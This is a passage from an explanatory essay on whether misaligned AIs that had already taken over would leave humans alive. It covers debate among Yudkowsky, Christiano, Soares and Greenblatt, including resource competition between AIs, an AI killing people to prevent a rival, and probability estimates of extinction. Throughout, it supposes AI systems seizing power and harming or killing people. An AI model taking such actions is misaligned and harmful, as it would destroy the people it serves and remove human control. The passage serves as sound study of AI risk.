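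Readers who commented on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* complained that it ignores Christiano's argument. One objected to the comparison with the billionaire because people would be asking to keep something they already have. A fairer comparison would be a founder who loses a small company in a hostile takeover and asks the new owner for a pension of $77 a year. Another reader compared Earth to a national park. Earth is only about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets, and governments set aside a larger share of their land. But governments mostly choose land that nobody badly wants, whereas an AI's first factories would be on Earth.

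The same readers disputed Yudkowsky's claim that capable systems go after everything they can get. He points to the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win or keep every pawn even when it is certain to win the game. One reader offered a counterexample in HexHex, a program that learned to play the board game Hex by maximising its chance of winning. Once HexHex is sure to win, it often takes longer than it needs to, and its developers found it hard to train this out. The two programs show that a system can be very good at a task without trying to get everything else it can, but they are weak evidence about how an AI that runs an economy would behave.

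An AI might also care about people too little for them to survive. Another reader imagined an AI that was willing to pay one dollar to keep a person alive. In an economy that was taking Earth apart, air and shelter would cost more than that, so the person would die. Even an AI that left a gap for sunlight in its collectors around the Sun would have to direct the collectors' infrared away from Earth. One reader estimated that Earth would otherwise receive about as much infrared from the collectors as sunlight. In a simple heat balance, doubling the heat that Earth absorbs warms it by about 54 K.

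Redwood Research lists three cases in which slight concern would not be enough. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered, though Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to make a deal. It might never get around to such a minor goal, as large organisations often don't. Or several AIs might be in an industrial race where any that slowed down would fall too far behind.

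Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after AIs take over. Growing a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it might win a war for one of them. Binder describes the same trap for countries. Soares, replying to Christiano in *But why would the AI kill us*, said he did not expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could win quickly. If he is right, competition is less of a danger, but the outcome depends on what that AI wants.

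Soares also expects an AI to kill people because they might build a rival, but this reason is weaker. One reply to his post points out that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what the person's own body uses.

Assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. He estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause human extinction, or 25% including other causes such as the takeover itself. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. A reader who accepted the reasoning gave no more than a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little. Nobody has data that could settle whose estimate is closer, so the figures mostly reflect how worried each of them is.

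Even the optimistic figures are about whether people would survive, not whether Earth would stay habitable. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping them in a shelter, because preserving Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants. He thinks preserving Earth would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but an AI that cared just enough to build the shelter would leave Earth uninhabitable outside it.
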